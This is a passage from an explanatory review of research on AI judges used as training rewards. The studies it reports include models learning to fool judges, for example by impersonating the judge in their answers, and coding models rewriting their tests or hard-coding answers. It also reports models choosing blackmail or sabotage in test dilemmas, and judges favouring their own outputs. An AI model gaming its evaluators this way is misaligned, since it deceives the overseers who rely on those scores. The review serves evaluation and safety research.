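The inequality holds because $m$ can't exceed 1 and $w$ can't be negative. A judge can overstate a model's accuracy only by passing wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment, accuracy started at 20.9%, which allowed a gap of at most 79 points. The measured gap was 73.5 points.

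The gap was much smaller when Zhou let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy before training was then 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was 8.6 to 12.5 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was 89% accurate and the judge slightly understated its accuracy. The 94% and 20% figures therefore describe a deliberately difficult case, and a developer shouldn't expect a gap that large from a model that is mostly right.

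But the judge can miss many wrong answers even when the gap is small. In one run with reasoning, on a variant of the mathematics problems, the gap was 8.6 points and the judge passed 54% of the wrong answers. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to pass.

That matters for safety certification, which often concerns behaviour that is already rare. If an agent misbehaves on 1% of tasks, the bound guarantees only that a judge overstates how often the agent behaves well by at most one percentage point, so a judge that reports no misbehaviour satisfies it.

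### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be more careful did not help much. Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if it was uncertain, but on a set of 128 problems it still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted a pass only if the two matched. False passes fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the model's answer. The same change reduced a Llama judge's false passes to 3.5%.

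A simple argument explains why this works. A judge that passes only matching answers can pass a wrong answer only by giving the same wrong answer itself. Let $s$ be the judge's accuracy on the problems that the model got wrong. Its false-pass rate then satisfies

$$m \le 1-s.$$

Zhou calls this the independence bound, because the judge has to reach its answer independently of the one it is grading. If seeing a wrong answer persuades the judge to copy it, we can't infer anything about $s$ from the judge's accuracy when working alone. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems on its own, which puts the bound at about 7%. The judge with the more careful instructions was far above the bound, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and comparing answers. The judge that committed first was well below the bound, since two wrong solutions don't have to agree.

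The value of $s$ also depends on what the judge and the model have in common. Suppose a judge solves 93% of all problems but only 60% of those the model gets wrong, because the two share some misconceptions. The ceiling is then 40% instead of 7%. Zhou's experiment was favourable in this respect because the judge was much better at solving the problems than the trained model. Both were the same Qwen model, but the trained model had to answer without reasoning and got only a fifth of the problems right.

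Making a judge write its own solution before grading doesn't help if the judge can't solve the problems. In the experiment with 16 programs per problem, the smallest judge overstated the pass rate by 59 points under ordinary grading and by 64 points when it had to write a solution first. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, writing a solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 points to 23.

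Zhou also trained the model with a stricter version of the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Over three runs, this version passed none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as the solution to a sum. Engineers can repair a backup correctly with different code. A judge asked whether an agent misled a user has no answer of its own to match against the transcript. The judge could commit to a rubric or an executable test before seeing what the agent did, and Zhou names both as future work. A program could run the test on the agent's code, but applying a rubric would require another judgement about the agent's behaviour, which the independence bound doesn't cover.

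### Weaker and stronger judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines why some judges are easier to exploit than others. Two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first learned to solve GSM8K problems with written working. Wang then trained them further against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in 12 model-judge pairings. The judges stayed fixed during training and gave an immediate yes or no without seeing the right answer.

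Average accuracy on withheld problems never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing, but approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The table shows the results after 150 training steps for the smaller model, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | Approval before | Approval after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Llama 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
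| OLMo 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Qwen 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |

The weakest judge ended up approving everything from a model that was almost always wrong. The false-pass rates of better judges tended to rise less. Wang measured each judge's quality before training as the chance that it scored a right answer above a wrong one, and compared this with the later rise in its false-pass rate, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also harder to exploit.

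Sharing a model family with the trained models did not make a judge easier to exploit here. The trained models were Qwen models, and the Qwen judge was the hardest to exploit among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A strong judge from the model's own family may therefore be a better source of reward than a weaker one from another company. Even so, the Qwen 7B judge passed about half of the wrong answers by the end.

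Most of the accepted answers that Wang examined were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen 7B judge accepted the answer.

Wang also trained both models by rewarding correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' verdicts seem to be why it had not improved before. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but the interval includes zero, so it may have failed to improve under the judges for another reason, such as too little training. However, too little training wouldn't explain why its accuracy fell so far under the weakest judges.

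Wang's design could not separate the effect of a judge's own quality from the effect of its lead over the model it grades, because the two usually increase together. In two preplanned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner, which counts against the lead as the explanation, but 12 pairings were too few to distinguish the two effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it also came from a different generation of Qwen models.

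The results also limit how far Zhou's finding about other families extends. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Answers that exploited the weakest Qwen judge hardly affected the Llama judge, while those that exploited the stronger Qwen judges partly worked on it. A weak judge's faults may be unique to it, in which case an outside evaluator would catch the wrong answers it missed.

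### Larger models and other kinds of task

Zhou and Wang's experiments used small models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern in a larger model at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model could reason at length before answering, but the judge saw only the final written solution.

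Training against the judge improved accuracy at first. The model started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 67% and peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

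Adding a critic slowed the decline. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play this role too, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which exploited a different weakness in the judge.

In other subjects, the kind of error affects how much of a judge's error the model carries over to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge passed wrong answers from the model trained on its verdicts 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had memorised each wrong answer for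 one question. Testing on new questions therefore removes most of this error.

Training on a judge's verdicts does not remove errors that apply to a whole category. One Qwen judge doubted answers about the capitals of former states and rejected 11 of the 12 correct ones in training. The trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire, although it still answered questions about present-day capitals. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal. A majority vote of five judges caused a similar loss because the judges shared the doubt. Yue and Vance also found that stylistic habits, such as writing longer answers, carry over to new questions.

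There is much less evidence on safety. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained Llama models against fixed judges on four tasks. On summaries, the correlation between a GPT-4 judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 during training. On a task about when to refuse unsafe requests, the models gamed the judge in 20% to 21% of the sampled cases, compared with 16% to 19% on the other tasks. But gaming here mostly means padding, bullet points and hedging, and a refusal can have all of those and still be safe. None of these experiments trained an agent against a safety judge and counted the harmful actions that the judge failed to flag.

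### When the auditor shares the training judge's bias

A developer might bring in a second judge to check whether the improvement is real. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) works out what such an audit would measure. It treats the training judge's score as the sum of the system's true quality, a systematic bias, such as a preference for confident explanations, and random noise. The auditor's score is the true quality plus some share $L$ of the same bias, plus its own errors, which average zero. $L$ is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to the training judge's bias, and 1 if the auditor is the training judge itself, used in the same way.

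Subtracting the average score before training from the average score afterwards gives

$$\text{audited gain} = \text{true gain} + L \times \text{growth in the training judge's bias}.$$

Suppose training improves a system by 2 points and also increases the training judge's bias towards the system by 10 points. The training judge reports a gain of 12. An auditor with $L = 0$ would report the true gain of 2, but one with $L = 0.8$ reports $2 + 0.8 \times 10 = 10$. This is close to the training judge's figure, so the developer may well take the audit as confirmation, although 8 of the auditor's 10 points are error.

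Random noise in the scores is easier to deal with than a bias the auditor shares. If a developer scores a system and 99 modified versions of it, all equally good, and keeps whichever scores highest, that version's score will exceed the original's by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise on average. An audit on fresh tasks, with noise unrelated to the first set of scores, will on average show no gain. Of 90 studies of self-improving AI systems that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 60% tested the result on tasks that weren't used for selection. This protects against noise but doesn't remove a shared bias.

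Zhou's experiment gives a rough idea of how large $L$ can be. Accuracy stayed flat, so most of the rise in each judge's approval came from increased bias. The training judge's false-pass rate on wrong answers rose by 25.5 points. The rate rose 97% and 77% as much for the other two Qwen judges, 60% as much for the Gemma judge and 35% as much for the Llama judge. These ratios are approximate because they come from one run and the Gemma judge already passed so many wrong answers that its rate had little room to rise. Still, they suggest that switching to another family reduces the shared bias without removing it.

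Knowing which families the judges belong to isn't enough to determine $L$, however. Chen and colleagues note that judges from different families can share a bias, and that the same model may share less of it under a different prompt. The formula also assumes that both judges' scores are on the same scale. Estimating $L$ requires a third grading method whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that runs the code or a fixed set of cases with known answers. Zhou had the answer key, but a developer who wants to know whether an agent has become more honest often has nothing comparable.

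## When the same instructions shape the behaviour and grade it

A judge from another company may catch mistakes that the training judge made in applying a rubric. But if it follows the same rubric, it will still pass a fault that the rubric leaves out, as in the backup example. The same is true of a shared company policy or set of principles.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 200 wrong. It says it is unsure in 150 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones. These warnings are useful because 75% of the answers with one are wrong, compared with only 6% of those without. The developer then trains the chatbot with a rubric that gives a point for stating uncertainty, whether or not the statement is true. The chatbot learns to add a warning to every answer. Its score for stating uncertainty rises from 20% to 100%, but it still gets 200 answers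 wrong, and patients can no longer tell which answers to doubt.

Any judge that applies this rubric correctly will award all 1,000 points, whichever company built the judge. Checking its scores against the rubric wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the judge has applied the rubric correctly. In the common-cause model, the omission adds to $g$, the share of unsafe systems that every related evaluator passes, even though these evaluators share only a text. Comparing the warnings with an answer key would expose the fault.

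### Rubrics that reward the wrong answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, each with its own rubric, with a strong judge supplying the reward. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

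On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. The weighting of the rubrics may explain this pattern. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Training raised the share of criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, while the share for the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

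Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and judges without a rubric can also have blind spots. Using a strong training judge instead of a weak one reduced the drop in overall quality on the medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95. The remaining loss is what we would expect if the rubric were partly at fault.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical advice but attributed it to the way rubrics add up their criteria. Training raised a small Qwen model's score on the usual kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same DeepSeek judge produced both sets of scores, so the difference came from the criteria.

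If the decision to send a patient to hospital is one of 30 equally weighted criteria, an answer that misses it loses a thirtieth of the points and can make them up by meeting an easier criterion, such as reminding the patient to drink water. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

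The researchers then kept every criterion word for word but gave credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them. This recovered a third of the loss. They also found that the original rubric had no criterion against recommending an unnecessary, high-risk medical test, so an answer lost no points for doing so. Regrouping alone could not repair this omission. A safety team that reuses a training rubric therefore also inherits its weights and its method of adding them up, which can hide a serious fault even when the rubric includes a criterion for it.

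### Training on a constitution, and on cases like the test

Some developers also train models on much more general documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, describing the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses, both of which can help train later models. Anthropic had already used an earlier set of principles in both ways in 2023, when it had a model revise its own answers to follow the principles and then rewarded the model using AI feedback based on those same principles.

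Anthropic calls the new constitution "no doubt flawed in many ways". The previous one was a list of standalone principles, but the new one explains the reasons behind its principles so that Claude can apply them in situations the text doesn't cover. If this works, Claude can work out what a missing rule would have been, so the omission does less harm. But a mistaken reason could do more harm than a mistaken rule, because it would affect many situations at once.

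*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared teaching a model reasons with training it on cases like the test. Anthropic's tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of trials. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

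The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant's actions were just as good as before, but it now explained them, and the misbehaviour rate on the test fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%. Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

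Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it also improved the audit results. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate on the test was much higher, at 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

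When a model that has never trained on dilemmas like these refuses to blackmail anyone, its refusal is some evidence of how it behaves under pressure in general. If it has trained on thousands of close variants, the same refusal may show only that it has learned to handle that kind of dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, trained on the artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differed in other ways too, so the dilemmas may not explain the whole difference.

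The audits were a better check than the original test because they covered situations unlike the training data, but they were not fully independent. Anthropic designed both the training and the audits, so both could omit a harm its staff had not considered. A shared document can also influence behaviour well beyond the cases it describes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about different descriptions of how they should behave. Identical training afterwards could lead the models to adopt different values.

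### Changing only the judge's prompt

A developer who can't change the judge may see rewriting its instructions as the next best option. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested this with ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the right answers for comparison.

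More detailed prompts made the judges stricter but hardly changed their accuracy, which averaged 96.5%. False passes made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and fell to 52.4% with the longest, which included detailed rules and worked examples. At the average accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so this change would reduce false passes from about 17 to 11 and raise wrong rejections from about 4 to 10. Switching models changed the balance of errors even more, by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for a change in prompt detail.

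Reducing false passes is valuable in a safety test, even if it means more false alarms. But the researchers couldn't detect an error that nearly all the judges shared, because they treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested judges on a task closer to safety, using 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and AI service agents. Each agent could change an airline's or a shop's database, and a policy document set out which changes were allowed. In one conversation, an agent politely cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 with a forbidden change and 55 in which the agent did everything correctly. Im then gave these conversations to three judges, with and without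 the policy.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. When asked whether agents had handled the customer's request correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed and wrongly failed them about equally often without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but failed most of the correct conversations, and its agreement with the human labels on that question fell from 74% to 58%.

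Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate rates precisely, and people also found the policy hard to apply. The two annotators initially agreed on whether an agent had complied with it in only 65% of conversations, and in 74% after discussing the criteria. Still, a developer who looked only at the forbidden changes would think the policy had fixed the judge.

A simple program did better on these cases. It compared whether a task called for a database change with whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two correct conversations. But it needed part of the answer key, and it could not check whether an expected change had the right content.

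### Self-preference when the criteria are objective

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested whether precise criteria limit a judge's leniency towards its own output. It used criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" in a piece of writing or a specific test for a piece of code. Its self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge passed its own outputs on criteria they had failed, divided by the same rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

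On the coding tests, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. One large Qwen model had a ratio of 0.83, so not every judge favoured itself. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming because the model was right on 97% of criteria, and a few errors can produce a large ratio. On the writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

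A strong model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped the coding outputs by how often all 12 judges had graded them correctly. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent bias. On the writing instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Even when clear wording settles what a criterion means, a judge can still be more willing to say that its own output meets it.

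### What a grader needs to share

One good reason to give a judge the developer's standard is that it can't enforce a policy it doesn't know. A judge that hasn't seen the airline's policy would take a polite cancellation for good service, even if the policy forbade it. In the news study described earlier, a Claude agent that had to devise its own standard for bad sources hardly agreed with the experts. If a tester and a developer have different goals, a failed test may show only that they disagree about what the model is for.

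But a tester can share the goal without sharing the wording of the criteria, the examples or the test cases. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much each kind of sharing can raise the scores of systems that search a collection of documents and write a report with citations. For each of 19 report requests, people had listed the key facts a good report should include. An AI judge checked whether a report contained those facts and whether its citations supported its claims.

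A system designed around the evaluation's goals scored at least 16% higher on every measure than a similar system designed for a different evaluation, and up to twice as high on some. The two systems differed in other ways, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Using the judge's prompt to remove sentences with weak citations raised the citation score by 18% to 20%. Giving the system the hidden list of key facts raised the share of those facts in its reports by 44% to 59%. With both the prompts and the list, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on every measure.

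Dietz and colleagues don't regard those near-perfect scores as real achievements. When they compared a report from the unmodified system with one produced using both the prompts and the list, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, but one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy. Some of the gain from knowing the judge's wording can therefore be real improvement, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

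For the medicine chatbot, the developer and the tester could share the goal of giving patients warnings they can rely on. A tester who writes new criteria from that goal would probably check the warnings against the right answers, on questions the developer has never seen. A tester who starts from the developer's rubric is more likely to keep the point awarded for stating uncertainty and improve its wording. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors but keeps the original rubric's intended requirements. That can fix a badly worded criterion, but it may not add one that the original rubric's writers never had in mind.

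A new rubric also can't make up for a goal that is too narrow. If both teams care only about whether patients can rely on the chatbot's answers, neither is likely to check whether it keeps patients' questions private.

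## How a rewarded shortcut spreads and outlives its reward

A shortcut can spread beyond the model that first learned it. Suppose the coding agent in the backup example has learned to discard error messages because its judge approved that. The developer saves the approved work and trains the next agent to imitate it, so the new agent discards errors before any judge has rewarded it. The developer then trains the next judge on the same work, which includes thousands of approved programs that discard errors, and that judge becomes more likely to accept such programs as ordinary code.

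With several evaluators, as with a single judge, training removes the faults they flag and leaves the ones they accept. The remaining faults are increasingly ones that every evaluator accepts, so the evaluators will report a clean result whether or not the company has a working backup.

### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless habit spread in roughly this way through OpenAI's models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

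In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped, and the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

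Users and staff noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful with language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's training outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

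OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Some rewarded outputs contained creature words, the model produced more of them, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

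OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

The account doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from imitating earlier outputs. The reward may also have acted on the model directly, because its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI reports no experiment that trained the same model with and without the creature examples. People caught the habit, but the evaluations didn't detect it. People could catch it because a goblin looks out of place in most answers. Code that discards an error is harder to spot because it looks normal.

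### How a small preference compounds

A judge needs only a mild preference for a shortcut to make it common. The following calculation is an illustration with invented acceptance rates. In each round, a model produces some work, a judge accepts part of it, and the next model learns to reproduce the accepted work in the same proportions. Let $s$ be the share of work that contains the shortcut. If the judge accepts the shortcut with probability $a_s$ and honest work with probability $a_h$, the share $s'$ in the next round satisfies

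$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{a_s}{a_h}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If the judge accepts the shortcut 90% of the time and honest work 60% of the time, the odds of the shortcut grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. Its share rises from 1% to 37% in ten rounds. Meanwhile, the judge's overall approval rate rises from 60% to 71%, which the developer could easily mistake for progress.

Suppose the developer also requires approval from a second judge, which decides on each piece of work independently of the first. If it has the same acceptance rates, the factor becomes $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$. If it accepts the shortcut only 30% of the time and honest work 60% of the time, the factor is $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and the shortcut dies out.

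| Rounds | One judge | Second judge with the same tastes | Second judge that accepts the shortcut 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 37% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 37% | 97% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99.9% | 0.003% |

In a single evaluation, a second judge with the same bias catches some of what the first one missed. In this loop, it makes the shortcut spread twice as fast, because work must now pass two judges that both accept the shortcut more often than honest work. An exact copy of the first judge, with identical verdicts, would have no effect. Making a judge stricter doesn't help either, since one that accepts the shortcut 9% of the time and honest work 6% of the time also gives a factor of 1.5.

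The same equation shows how a shortcut can outlive its reward. If the developer stops using the judge after ten rounds and trains on unfiltered output, the factor becomes 1, so the shortcut stops spreading but stays at 37%.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result by modelling image generators that train on the pictures users pick from a handful of options. If a generator trains on these picks alone, its average reward keeps rising until the generator produces only the highest-reward images that the original could make. Adding real data in every round limits how far the generator can drift.

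Fresh data has a similar effect in the illustration. If half of each round's training data is new human work, with the shortcut in 1% of it, the shortcut settles at about 2%, even though the original judge still chooses the other half. If only a tenth is new human work, the shortcut settles at about 70%. With these acceptance rates, the tipping point is about a third new human work.

Whether a shortcut survives also depends on how the developer combines two judges. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which one of two reward functions, chosen at random, makes each selection. If the two functions favour clearly different outputs, the model settles on a mixture, in roughly the proportions in which the developer uses the functions. This helps keep a variety of writing styles, but it is bad for safety because a shortcut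 that only one function favours can survive indefinitely. In the illustration, the shortcut dies out because the developer requires both judges to approve.

### When tastes change too

The illustration keeps the judges' preferences fixed, but in an ecology they can shift towards whatever the models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies this with human users whose preferences adapt to a model's output. When the model trains only on outputs that users have chosen, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces nothing else and users' preferences match it completely. The output the model ends up producing therefore need not be the one users preferred at the start. The theory is about people, but a judge that a developer keeps retraining on its models' output is in much the same position.

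An evaluator with different preferences may also become harder to find. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) modelled a network of models that each train on their own real data and on one another's outputs. They found that this exchange makes the models more alike.

Suppose, for example, that the answers in one company's real data average 100 words and those in another's average 300. Each model learns only the average length. If both train on equal amounts of real and synthetic data, with the synthetic half drawn equally from the two models, their averages settle at 150 and 250 words. This halves the gap, although neither company set out to copy the other. Wei and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data and small images, so the tests provide little evidence of how fast language models converge. But training on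 each other's outputs is one possible reason, besides rising accuracy, why models from different companies might make more of the same mistakes.

### Fewer than 200 bad examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed a shortcut from one model to others. They used an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its answer and the file with the test that checked it, so it could either solve the problem or rewrite the test to accept any answer.

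OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 attempts and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. As many developers do, Khalifa and colleagues kept every attempt that passed the test, 15,599 in all. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The researchers trained other models to imitate the whole set, then applied reinforcement learning with the same editable test as the main reward.

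Without this imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several of the other six did too. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating on 96% of problems, almost always by overriding the test. One of the two models that had learned to cheat without examples instead changed the target number to one it could reach. The models that imitated examples therefore seem to have picked up a particular method as well as a tendency to cheat.

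The models hardly cheated right after the imitation stage, so a safety test at that point would have found almost nothing. Once the reward favoured cheating, most of them began to cheat within 100 steps. However, a Llama model of similar size stayed near zero throughout, and some of the smaller models cheated on fewer than 20% of problems. In further tests with 2,000 examples, a higher proportion of cheating examples made small models start cheating earlier.

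The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems, where cheating meant hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. Among the Qwen model's solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. These percentages are rough because a GPT-5 nano judge identified the cheating, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

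### Judges that favour their students

Training data can also pass on the features that a judge prefers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge tends to favour models trained on its outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. They did the same with a Qwen model. The three models that wrote the answers then acted as judges and compared the trained copies in pairs.

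The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when its rival's teacher does. Its average win rate is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than 50%, so that student's score is 24%. The overall score is the average of the two students' scores. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%.

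They then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same developer but another series | 2.8% |

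The second and third rows matter most for an ecology. In these rows, one Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and wrote the training data for another. The second model never trained on the judge's own text, but the judge favoured it almost as much as a model that did. Someone who checked only which companies made the models would consider a Mistral model and a GPT-4o judge unrelated.

The low figure in the last row is hard to interpret because those judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and may have been worse at noticing differences. The effect also varied a lot between teachers. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. The score compares two judges, so a value near zero can mean that neither favours its student or that both favour the same outputs.

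The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked to identify them, they scored at chance or somewhat below it. A small classifier trained to tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

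The score was 23.6% when students imitated a teacher's answers, but 5.2% when they learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers. Mixing in other data lowered the score in proportion, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The effect was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. Preference leakage is therefore likely to matter more when a judge assesses tone or helpfulness than when it checks a calculation.

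### Traits carried by unrelated data

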